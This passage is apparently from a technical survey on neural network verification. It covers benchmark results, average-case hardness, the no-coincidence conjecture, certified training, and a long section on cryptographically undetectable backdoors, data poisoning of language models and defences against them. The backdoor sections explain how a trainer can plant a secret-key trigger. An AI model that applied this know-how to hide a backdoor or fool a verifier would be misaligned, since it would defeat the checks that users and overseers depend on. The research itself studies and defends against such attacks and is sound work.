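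The benchmark closest to language is safeNLP, which verifies a classifier with 128 hidden neurons rather than the language model that supplies its input. The benchmark uses sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human or ask for medical advice, along with generated variations of each sentence. The language model turns each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The classifier must give the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains a sentence's variations. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A new rewording may still fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and the proof does not check how the language model produces the 30 numbers.

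Some researchers have begun to work on language models directly. *ZonoGPT* (2026) is an attempt to extend zonotopes, a type of set that many verifiers use to bound neuron values, to large GPT models. A useful property would also have to cover far more than small changes to one input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, and producing each answer takes a long series of runs through the network.

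Statistical methods avoid the growth in computation by giving up certainty. NNV and its successor n2v both offer conformal prediction, which only requires running the network on sampled inputs. For example, if a tool draws 999 inputs at random and records the largest output, the chance that another random input produces a larger output is at most 1 in 1,000. This works for any network that can be run, regardless of size. But the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

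## Defining average-case hardness for trained networks

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the instances in the 2026 competition, but that figure depends on which instances people had collected. Any claim that trained networks are easy or hard to verify on average needs a distribution, a rule that gives every possible instance a probability. Researchers have not agreed on one for trained networks, and the candidates give different answers.

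### Levin's distributional problems

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case hardness in 1986. He paired a problem with a distribution over its instances of each size n, and researchers now call such a pair a distributional problem. An algorithm solves it efficiently on average if its running time T satisfies

E[T^ε] = O(n)

for some fixed ε > 0. The small power is there for the reason that later led Bläser and Manthey to use one in smoothed analysis: a plain average depends too heavily on the choice of computer.

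How hard verification is on average depends on the distribution of instances. If the distribution always picks a network whose weights are all zero, verification is trivial. Li and Vitányi described a distribution that gives more probability to instances with short descriptions, and under it every algorithm's average time is within a constant factor of its worst-case time. The phrase "the instance of size n on which this algorithm runs longest" is a short description of the worst instance, so that instance gets a share of the probability that does not shrink as n grows. If the share is a thousandth, the average time is at least a thousandth of the worst-case time. No program can sample from this distribution, so the theory considers only distributions that an efficient program can compute or sample.

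Even with that restriction, nobody knows whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with current knowledge:

- Algorithmica: P = NP, or something close to it, so even the worst instances are easy.
- Heuristica: hard instances exist, but every NP problem is easy on average under every distribution that an efficient program can sample.
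- Pessiland: some problems are hard on average, but nobody can efficiently generate hard instances together with their solutions.
- Minicrypt: people can generate hard instances with known solutions, but public-key encryption is impossible.
- Cryptomania: public-key encryption is possible.

A training program turns random bits and data into a network, so if the data can be sampled efficiently, the trained networks can be too. In Heuristica, verifying these networks would therefore be easy on average, even though the problem is NP-hard. In Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, some distribution is hard, but it need not be the one that training produces.

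### Three random parts

Ladner and colleagues define an instance as a network, a specification with conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. Apart from the time limit, a distribution over instances has to cover the network, the input region and the property. For local robustness, the network depends on the architecture, the training data and the random initial weights. The region depends on the image and the perturbation radius, and the property depends on the class that the network should return. These parts are not independent, because researchers often test a network at the radius they trained it for.

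The distribution of properties alone can determine average-case hardness. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain branch and bound has a true maximum of 2 when its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3. If the property is y ≤ t, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, then 20% of the properties are false, the bound proves 70% without a split, and only 10% need one. If t is instead drawn from between 2 and 3, practically every instance needs a split.

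Levin's definition also requires instances of unlimited size, whereas CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, all of the same resolution. A theorem about trained networks would have to specify how the architecture, data, resolution and perturbation radius change as the instance size n grows, and there is no standard rule for this.

### Random weights

Networks with random weights are the easiest to analyse. Take

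f(x) = (1/√m) · [a1·max(0, w1·x) + ... + am·max(0, wm·x)],

where each a is 1 or −1 at random, the entries of each w are independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Let x have d coordinates and length √d. Each product w·x is then a standard normal number, and f(x) is typically about 0.7 in size. The gradient of f also has length about 0.7, so moving x a distance of roughly 1 in the right direction should bring the output to zero, and moving slightly further should change the class. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR image, x has length 55, so this is a change of about 2%. In a wide network, the step changes each neuron's input by only about 0.02, so few neurons switch state and the estimate holds.

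Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for most random networks whose layers get narrower, and most inputs x of dimension d, gradient descent finds a change of length O(‖x‖/√d) that alters the class. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that a single gradient step is enough for random networks with one hidden layer, if the number of neurons is greater than d but less than exponential in d. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to any constant depth.

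Verifying the robustness of random networks is therefore easy on average at radii above this scale, because the property is almost always false and an attack soon finds a counterexample. At smaller radii many properties may be true, and a proof has to cover every direction in which x can move. If the radius is 0.5, each neuron's input can vary by about 0.5 either way, because each w has length about 1. About 38% of standard normal numbers are within 0.5 of zero, so a network with 1,000 neurons has about 380 unstable ones. The theorems on adversarial examples do not establish whether such instances usually have short proofs. They also do not account for training, and robust training is designed to remove exactly these small changes that alter the class.

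### A stated training procedure

Konstantin Kaulen's experiment on standard and wide image classifiers comes closest to measuring an average for trained networks. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of its 60,000 α,β-CROWN runs, or 5%, timed out.

This experiment samples the input regions well but uses only one network for each setting, so it cannot show how much the timeout rate would vary with different initial weights. The result is also specific to one verifier and to networks trained to make proofs easier. No theorem appears to bound the verification time of networks that gradient descent produces from realistic data.

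### Random formulas as networks

We can prove more about networks that encode random formulas. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) use an encoding much like Sälzer and Lange's, in which the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Any distribution over formulas thus becomes a distribution over networks. A verifier that was fast on most of the networks would also settle most of the formulas quickly, so if the formulas are hard on average, the networks are too. For example, uniformly random 3-SAT formulas with six clauses per variable are above the satisfiability threshold, so nearly all large ones are unsatisfiable. Nearly all also require exponentially long resolution refutations. The search trees of the simplest branch-and-bound verifiers amount to such refutations, so these verifiers take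 exponential time on nearly all the networks.

A conjecture by Uriel Feige would extend this to every sound polynomial-time verifier. He proposed in 2002 that, at any large constant density, no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most random 3-SAT formulas without sometimes rejecting a satisfiable one. If he is right, no such verifier can prove most of the corresponding networks safe.

Neither result extends to trained networks. In Levin's theory, hardness carries over from one distribution to another only if the second gives the hard instances at least as much probability as the first, up to a polynomial factor. Weights that encode a formula almost never arise at random, and there is no known reason why training should produce them often enough.

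The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses this kind of encoding. Its 100 networks come from formulas with 2 to 100 variables and one to five times as many clauses, so none has more than 700 hidden neurons. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the answers were known in advance because the benchmark is meant to expose bugs in verifiers. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 instances. NNV and n2v found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable. SobolBox, which only searches for counterexamples, found satisfying assignments for 49 formulas.

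The way people generate such formulas can make them much easier than uniformly random ones. For a related set of 96 networks, Manino and colleagues started each unsatisfiable formula with the clauses (x) and (not x), then repeatedly replaced a clause C with (C or y) and (C or not y) for some variable y. Resolving the two new clauses gives C back, so a formula with 500 clauses built this way has a refutation of only 499 steps. For the satisfiable formulas, they chose an assignment, then added random clauses that it satisfies. The competition's formulas probably have a similar origin, since uniformly random formulas with few clauses per variable are almost never unsatisfiable. If so, the verifiers' success on them is not evidence about uniformly random 3-SAT.

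### Competition benchmarks

People who propose benchmarks often remove easy instances. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, they dropped every image that CROWN, a bound propagation method without splitting, could prove robust, but kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total. SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN and an optimised version of CROWN, found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 instances and proved none robust. α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, by contrast, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. The filter probably explains most of this difference, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

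α,β-CROWN's success rate of 80% on CIFAR-100 therefore applies only to the images that survived the filter. If the filter had removed half of all images, the rate without it would have been about 90%. If it had removed nine tenths, the rate would have been about 98%. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed easy instances of both kinds, those that a CROWN-like method could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

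Kaulen also turned his experiment into a benchmark by choosing ten instances per network according to run time. Two had taken less than 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100, and three between 100 and 1,000, while three had timed out. Instances that had timed out made up 5% of the full set but 30% of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN decided 95% of the full set but only 63% of the benchmark, where it also had less time per instance, 360 seconds on average.

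Even when a benchmark states its random procedure, the instances should be checked against it. The two-level lattice benchmark compares a network's output with a random threshold, using an inequality whose direction is also random. The threshold is about equally likely to fall inside or outside the range of outputs. A threshold inside the range always allows a counterexample, and one outside allows a counterexample half the time, so about three quarters of the properties should be false. But in the 2026 competition, the best tools proved 20 of the 32 properties and found counterexamples for only 12.

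### The no-coincidence conjecture

An alternative to averaging over instances is to ask why a particular system has an unlikely property. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, turned this idea into a conjecture about circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

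The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C were a random permutation, each would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving such an output, so the probability of P would be roughly

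(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, about a million inputs should violate P, and the chance that none does is about 2^(−1,500,000). Yet the circuit that negates every bit satisfies P, for an obvious reason.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker V, which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length
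- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation

Only the second condition involves a distribution. If it covered all circuits without P instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. The equivalence holds because P can encode unsatisfiability. For any formula F with n variables, there is a circuit that takes three n-bit blocks x, y and z, flips every bit of z if x violates F, and otherwise changes nothing. This circuit has property P exactly when F is unsatisfiable.

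Because the second condition is weaker, an explanation that V accepts does not prove P, so a sound verifier could not use V in place of a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. It then has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and the only structure it can rely on is the unchanged block, which the other 63% also have. It would therefore accept those as well.

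The choice of distribution was a problem here too. The first version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property that the output is always 1. But many natural distributions of deep random circuits consist mostly of circuits with a constant output, so the property is not a coincidence. A checker could also meet the conditions without any explanation, by testing a few random inputs. The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. Testing a few random inputs was no longer enough, but random circuits still tended to have constant outputs, which led to the reversible version.

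Hilton, replying to comments on the conjecture, accepts the objection that some coincidences happen by luck when there are enough opportunities. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so an event with a probability of 1% should occur in around ten of them without any special reason. With n = 20, the center's suggested model of random circuits allows at most about 2^231,000 choices of gates and wiring. If random circuits behave like random permutations, each has P with a probability of 2^(−1,500,000), so there are far too few choices to expect even one example by luck. Hilton says that if random reversible circuits turned out to have P often, the center would have to abandon the conjecture.

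awestover's blog post *refuting NCP* argues that the principle should hold for many roughly compressible systems, for "dumb reasons", but not in general. awestover later marked the attempted counterexamples as not counting. Separately, the conjecture implies only that a short explanation exists. Finding it could still be infeasible, as with short resolution refutations.

The Alignment Research Center cares about the conjecture because trained networks also have a surprising property, which is that they make far smaller errors on their training data than random networks would. If the conjecture is false, the center may lose confidence that such behaviour always has the kind of explanation it seeks, and may change its research direction. A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), proves that the conjecture implies a stronger form of itself under a further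 plausible assumption.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to questions that are easier to test. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an agenda built around a "Matching Sampling Principle". Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* summarises the current goal as predicting properties of a network's outputs on a given distribution of inputs, with accuracy certifiably at least as good as sampling. Such a method could estimate how often a network fails on those inputs, but a low estimate would not prove that the network never fails.

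## Networks made hard to verify by cryptography

Cryptographers routinely specify a distribution on which a problem is hard, whereas NP-hardness implies only that hard instances exist. Nobody has yet found such a distribution for trained networks. In cryptography, a key generator draws a random problem together with its solution, and researchers believe that anyone not given the solution would need an infeasible amount of time to find it. For example, a computer can multiply two random 1,000-bit primes almost instantly, but no known method can recover the primes from the product on existing machines.

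### Hard instances on demand

The link to verification can be made precise with a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function G that stretches a random n-bit seed into 2n bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Whether any seed produces a given 2n-bit string y is a SAT question, and it can be encoded as a network that has a counterexample exactly when such a seed exists. Someone who computes y from a seed gets an unsafe network and knows a counterexample. If y is truly random, the network is almost certainly safe, because only 2^n of the 2^(2n) strings have a seed.

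A sound verifier never certifies the unsafe networks. If it ran in polynomial time and certified even 1% of the safe ones, it could be used to distinguish random strings from pseudorandom ones, which would break the generator. So if the generator is secure, a sound polynomial-time verifier must leave nearly all the safe networks undecided. But these networks are built to encode circuits and are clearly different from networks produced by training.

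### Undetectable planted backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) came much closer to real networks. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company plants a backdoor in the network and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the network's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

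The backdoor is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time algorithm A, the difference

|Pr[A outputs 1 on a clean network] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a planted one]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the security parameter n grows. A clean network is one that the honest training procedure produces. Black-box undetectability covers algorithms that can only run the network on inputs of their choice. White-box undetectability also covers algorithms that read all the weights. The paper has three main results:

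| Networks covered | Undetectability | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any training procedure | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights; only the output weights are trained | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights; only the output threshold is trained | White-box | Planted clique is hard |

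In the black-box result, even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the planted network differs from the original, because doing so would amount to forging a digital signature. If the original network was robust, the planted one has a counterexample near every input, but no efficient attack or verifier can produce one. Reading the weights may still reveal that somebody has added something.

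The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Unusually, their worst-case hardness is known to imply average-case hardness, so a detector that worked on random networks would lead to a quantum algorithm for every lattice. The result still doesn't follow from P ≠ NP, because the versions used in cryptography are probably not NP-hard.

The planted clique assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has added a clique to a random graph when that clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. For a graph with a million vertices, the square root is 1,000, and the largest clique before anything is added has fewer than about 40 vertices. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof for the ReLU networks.

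### The consequence for verifiers

A polynomial-time verifier is one of the algorithms in the definition, with "certified" as output 1. If it certifies networks as free of such backdoors and never certifies a backdoored one, white-box undetectability implies that it certifies only a negligible fraction of clean networks. Certifying even one clean network in a thousand would contradict the assumption.

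An honest company could not get around this by attaching a proof to its network. The white-box results hold even if the detector is given the training data and the random choices made in training. If the company could efficiently compute a proof from these, the detector could too.

The argument needs a property that clean networks have and planted ones lack, and local robustness may not be such a property. In a clean cosine network, consider the values of one hidden unit on two inputs at distance r. Their average product is

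½ · e^(−2π²r²),

or about 10^(−9) at r = 1. A random step of length 1 therefore gives almost unrelated values throughout the hidden layer and probably changes the class about half the time. The planted changes have length at least 2, so a verifier could correctly reject clean and planted networks alike for lack of robustness at that distance.

A better candidate is the property that no single small change reverses the class of every input. Clean cosine networks probably have this property, while in the planted ones the same secret change works everywhere. (This is also a weakness for the attacker, since anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse it.)

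In the worst case, too, checking this property is harder than checking robustness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies whether some trigger works on every input, when the trigger's values come from a finite list. For ReLU networks, this is as hard as deciding quantified Boolean formulas with one block of "there exists" quantifiers followed by one block of "for all" quantifiers. Polynomially many robustness checks would not settle it unless two complexity classes widely believed to be different are equal. Wurm points out that this worst-case result and the cryptographic one, which concerns a particular distribution, do not imply each other.

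### Refusing networks without a proof

A user can still avoid accepting a planted network by refusing every network that comes without a proof, but this also means refusing clean networks from the covered classes.

Efficient verification can also rule out some undetectable backdoors. Suppose a training procedure produces networks that an efficient verifier can prove robust on 66% of test images, as α,β-CROWN did for one of Konstantin Kaulen's CIFAR-10 classifiers. A backdoored network that was white-box undetectable relative to this procedure would have to be provably robust on about the same share. Each proof rules out a trigger within the certified radius of its image, so the backdoor would need larger changes to work on those images. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, which is right for procedures that admit white-box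 undetectable backdoors. A procedure whose networks can be certified efficiently does not admit undetectable backdoors with such small triggers.

The client could also check how the company trained the network. Cryptographic protocols let a company prove that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. In the white-box results the attacker tampers only with the random choices, so the client would also have to supply those choices or generate them jointly with the company. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof is also less useful when the client is paying for expertise and has no agreed procedure to check against.

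### Ordinary training

The white-box theorems cover networks whose hidden layer stays random, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason and leave open whether its backdoors would survive further training. They prove that any network can be rewritten, with only a constant-factor increase in size, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, but the rewriting is visible to anyone who reads the weights.

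Later work covers more kinds of networks but relies on stronger assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how other researchers used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box backdoors to other neural networks and language models. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart.

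The paper studies statistical undetectability, which holds even against detectors with unlimited time. This is less of an obstacle to verification than it sounds, because a detector with unlimited time could search for every counterexample, so clean networks must have counterexamples almost as often as networks where an attacker planted one. A complete verifier would be right to reject both, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing where the planted counterexample is.

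An attacker who can only poison the training data seems unable to use cryptography to protect the trigger rule, which determines which inputs activate the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the rule affects training only through the examples' labels. Suppose that training on 10,000 such examples produces a network that follows the rule with 95% accuracy on both triggers and other inputs. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

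Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The result assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice. It also concerns reconstructing a rule, so it gives no method for detecting whether a network has a backdoor. However, it suggests that an attacker must control the weights or the randomness of training, not just some of the labels, to get the protection in the 2022 theorems.

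### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove any backdoor a model might have, without first checking whether it has one, to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The paper credits the analogy to Or Zamir.

Suppose the correct output is known to be a linear function of one input, and a suspect model returns 50 at x = 0.3. The defender ignores this answer and queries the model at two random points, say 0.6 and 0.9. If it returns 2.2 and 2.8, the line through these two points gives 1.6 at x = 0.3. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of random pairs contain a wrong value, so the median of the estimates from many pairs is reliable.

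For a model with n inputs, the defender samples two points on a line through the input in question, so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the allowed region. The attacker cannot corrupt the model at many points in this region without making it visibly inaccurate. The number of queries does not depend on n, but extrapolating from the two points magnifies small errors by a factor of about n, so the model has to be very accurate on most inputs.

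A second method produces an entire clean model. Any function of n inputs that are each 1 or −1 is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. The method assumes that the true labels are close to a function h whose non-zero weights all have size at least τ. It works as follows:

1. If the suspect model and h both have a mean squared error of at most τ²/36, none of their weights differ by more than τ/3. The non-zero weights of h therefore have size at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and all the others at most τ/3.
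2. An efficient algorithm queries the suspect model and lists the parities with large weights. The list is correct whatever the attacker did.
3. The defender estimates those weights again from trusted data. The resulting model depends on the suspect one only through the list, which the attacker cannot influence.

This covers decision trees of depth log n, among other functions. For n = 1,000, a standard way of learning such functions from data alone takes around 10^30 steps, while the new method takes polynomial time. But the new method requires that the suspect model be wrong on at most about 3 in 100 million inputs.

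Both methods also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that tasks such as image recognition have the required structure. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because querying the suspect model does not make learning easier for arbitrary distributions. Removing a backdoor by queries can then be as hard as training a new model.

The 2022 paper also proposed a removal method that averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of each input. The method works only if the trigger's size is limited, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

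### Flagging a suspicious input

A defender may not need to clean the network if it can recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a class of functions:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the distribution.
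3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it first, they could start from a function that already had a backdoor and remove the backdoor, which could look identical to inserting one.

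With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns from random inputs labelled by the function it received, predicts the label of the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the function gives a different label.

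Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. With 250,000 examples, there is at most a 25% chance that any of them is an altered input. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote removes most of that risk. The prediction method is wrong on at most 0.4% of unaltered examples. In total, the defender errs less than about 2% of the time.

Limiting the defender's computing time changes which classes can be defended. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but the converse is false. Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defence if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can compute all such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network. By contrast, polynomial-size decision trees have a fast defence when inputs are uniformly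 distributed. It takes no longer than evaluating a single tree, which is faster than learning one.

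## Selection and training that change how hard a network is to verify

A planted backdoor needs an attacker, but a network that a verifier cannot settle could also turn up by chance, because developers often train many candidates and keep the best. Suppose that a verifier would time out on one candidate in 100,000. If a developer trains 100,000 independent candidates, the probability of at least one timeout is

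1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

With 500,000 candidates, the probability that the verifier times out on at least one is above 99%. But candidates fine-tuned from the same parent are not independent, and may all be hard or all be easy to verify. If 100,000 candidates came in 100 families of 1,000, and the verifier timed out on either all members of a family or none, the probability would be only about 0.1%.

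A developer may also produce a hard-to-verify network without choosing it. If the choice is unrelated to hardness, the verifier times out on the chosen network with probability 1 in 100,000, however many candidates there were.

### What would favour hard networks

Let p be the share of candidates on which the verifier times out. Suppose a fraction a of these candidates pass the developer's selection, and a fraction b of the others do. The share of hard networks among those selected is then

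p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

If a and b are equal, this equals p. For p = 1/100,000 and a = 1, it rises to about 1% if b is one in a thousand, and to 91% if b is one in a million. Hard networks therefore make up most of the selected networks only if selection is strict and strongly favours them.

Selecting networks for good test results can somewhat favor ones that are hard to verify. Adversarial training trains a network on the worst inputs that an attack can find. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that this makes networks resist attacks but leaves them hard to verify. They cite an ImageNet classifier that kept 57.7% accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by 4/255. The best verified accuracy was 9.54%, for changes of only 1/255 and on smaller versions of the images. These figures come from different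 networks, but they suggest that a developer who ranks candidates by their resistance to attack will often prefer networks whose robustness no verifier can determine.

Other kinds of hardness give a network no advantage in such a ranking. For example, ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, so tests of behaviour cannot favour either version. Only the verification step can favour one, through its rule for timeouts or through errors in the verifier.

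### Three rules for a timeout

When the verifier times out on a design, a developer can accept the design, reject it, or run weaker tests on it, such as attacks and random sampling. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs are unsafe. A sound verifier proves 800 safe, finds counterexamples in 90, and times out on the other 110, 10 of which are unsafe. Suppose the weaker tests catch half of those 10 and pass every safe design.

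| Rule for timeouts | Designs that pass | Unsafe designs that pass | Safe designs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 910 | 10 | 0 |
| Reject | 800 | 0 | 100 |
| Weaker tests | 905 | 5 | 0 |

If the developer picks a passing design at random, accepting designs that timed out carries about a 1% risk of choosing an unsafe one. But suppose the unsafe designs outperform all the safe ones, perhaps because they skip a precaution that reduces performance. If the developer then picks the best performer, it is certain to be one of the 10 unsafe designs that timed out. Weaker tests leave five of these designs, so the developer still picks an unsafe one.

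Under rejection, the chosen design is safe as long as the verifier is sound, but the developer cannot use the 100 safe designs that the verifier cannot settle. If almost no designs passed, developers would be under pressure to relax the rule. Until then, rejection encourages them to build designs that the verifier can settle, much as hardware designers may rework a circuit until their tools can check it.

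Research on robust training usually follows the rejection rule. For example, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) defines certified accuracy so that an undecided input counts the same as one with a counterexample.

VNN-COMP's scoring is similar, since a timeout earns nothing, but it leaves some room for guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If every wrong answer were detected, guessing that a property holds would gain points on average only if the guess had a better than 93.75% chance of being right. But a false claim of safety loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. If other tools found counterexamples to half of the false claims, the break-even probability would fall to 87.5%.

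A verifier's errors can therefore raise its score when counterexamples are scarce. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later proved unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The error was accidental, but it would have counted in Marabou's favor in a ranking by number of claimed proofs.

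### Counterexamples that attacks miss

To test verifiers on difficult instances with known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with hidden counterexamples. Their training objective makes a network misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every instance on which it found a counterexample. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also contains ordinary instances, so developers cannot assume every property is false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

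The 2026 competition included 60 instances inspired by this work. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, Vibecheck for 39, n2v for 14, NeuralSAT for 13 and PyRAT for 7. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard gradient attack to find counterexamples, found none. A developer who tested these networks with that attack alone would have missed at least 45 unsafe instances.

Weaker tests can therefore fail badly on networks trained to defeat them. But people built these networks deliberately to fool attacks, so they are not evidence of how often ordinary training produces such networks.

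### Moving the proof search to the producer

The user of a network can avoid the search for a proof by requiring the producer to supply one. George Necula's proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, applies this idea to programs from untrusted sources:

1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a ban on reading memory outside a given area.
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
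3. The user's checker works out from the program what has to be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it.

The user has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the producer or the tool that found the proof. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer holds for it and the user rejects it, or the proof still holds and the altered program is safe too.

The producer of a neural network could run branch and bound for months and send the user the final tree of cases, with a certificate for each case. The producer could also use knowledge of how the network was designed, which an outside verifier lacks. The producer would then have to deal with any timeouts, and the user would reject any network that came without a valid proof.

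The user still has to check the whole proof. One drone-control problem mentioned earlier needed more than a billion cases, which would take a single processor about 12 days at a millisecond per case. If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system leaves some safe networks without short proofs, so some producers would have to change the network instead of searching longer for a short proof. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing methods for producing proofs are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot be used to check the claims of most others.

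*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems. It combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate. The proof holds only relative to the world model, so proof-carrying designs protect against failures of proof search but not against a wrong description of what needs proving. If the model omits a way of causing harm, a design that causes harm in that way can still have a valid proof, and selecting for high performance could favour it.

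### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also apply pressure in the helpful direction, through certified training. Ideally, such training would minimise the robust loss, which is the highest value of the training loss for any allowed change to the input. Computing this exactly is as hard as verification, so the methods work with two estimates:

- L_adv, the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which is never higher than the robust loss
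- L_ver, the loss computed from a verifier's bounds, which is never lower

An early method from 2018 trains on an L_ver computed with interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only the range of each neuron. These bounds are loose, but De Palma and colleagues note that tighter bounds generally make the loss harder to optimise. The perturbation radius usually starts at 0 and increases gradually during training. The resulting networks are easy to verify, even with simple bounds, but lose a lot of standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs).

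Later methods try to reduce this loss of accuracy. CROWN-IBP uses tighter linear bounds early in training and moves to intervals later. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the input that the attack found, so its loss may be lower than the robust loss. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, simply mixes the two estimates:

L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver, with α between 0 and 1.

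This α is unrelated to the one in α,β-CROWN. For a classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the correct class wins. Suppose the true worst margin is 1, the attack finds a margin of 1.2, and interval bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −3. Then L_adv is 0.26, the robust loss is 0.31 and L_ver is 3.05. The mixed loss is 0.29 with α = 0.01, slightly below the robust loss, and 1.66 with α = 0.5. A larger α makes training put more weight on tightening the interval bounds, even if the classifier is already robust.

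At α = 0, the method is ordinary adversarial training, which leaves networks hard to verify. Near α = 1, simple bounds can prove much more, but standard accuracy falls. De Palma and colleagues found that matching the robust loss more closely does not necessarily give a better compromise between accuracy and verifiability. The best α depends partly on the verifier used on the finished network, and less precise verifiers need larger values. With careful tuning, MTL-IBP and related methods improved on the best earlier standard and verified accuracy on TinyImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet.

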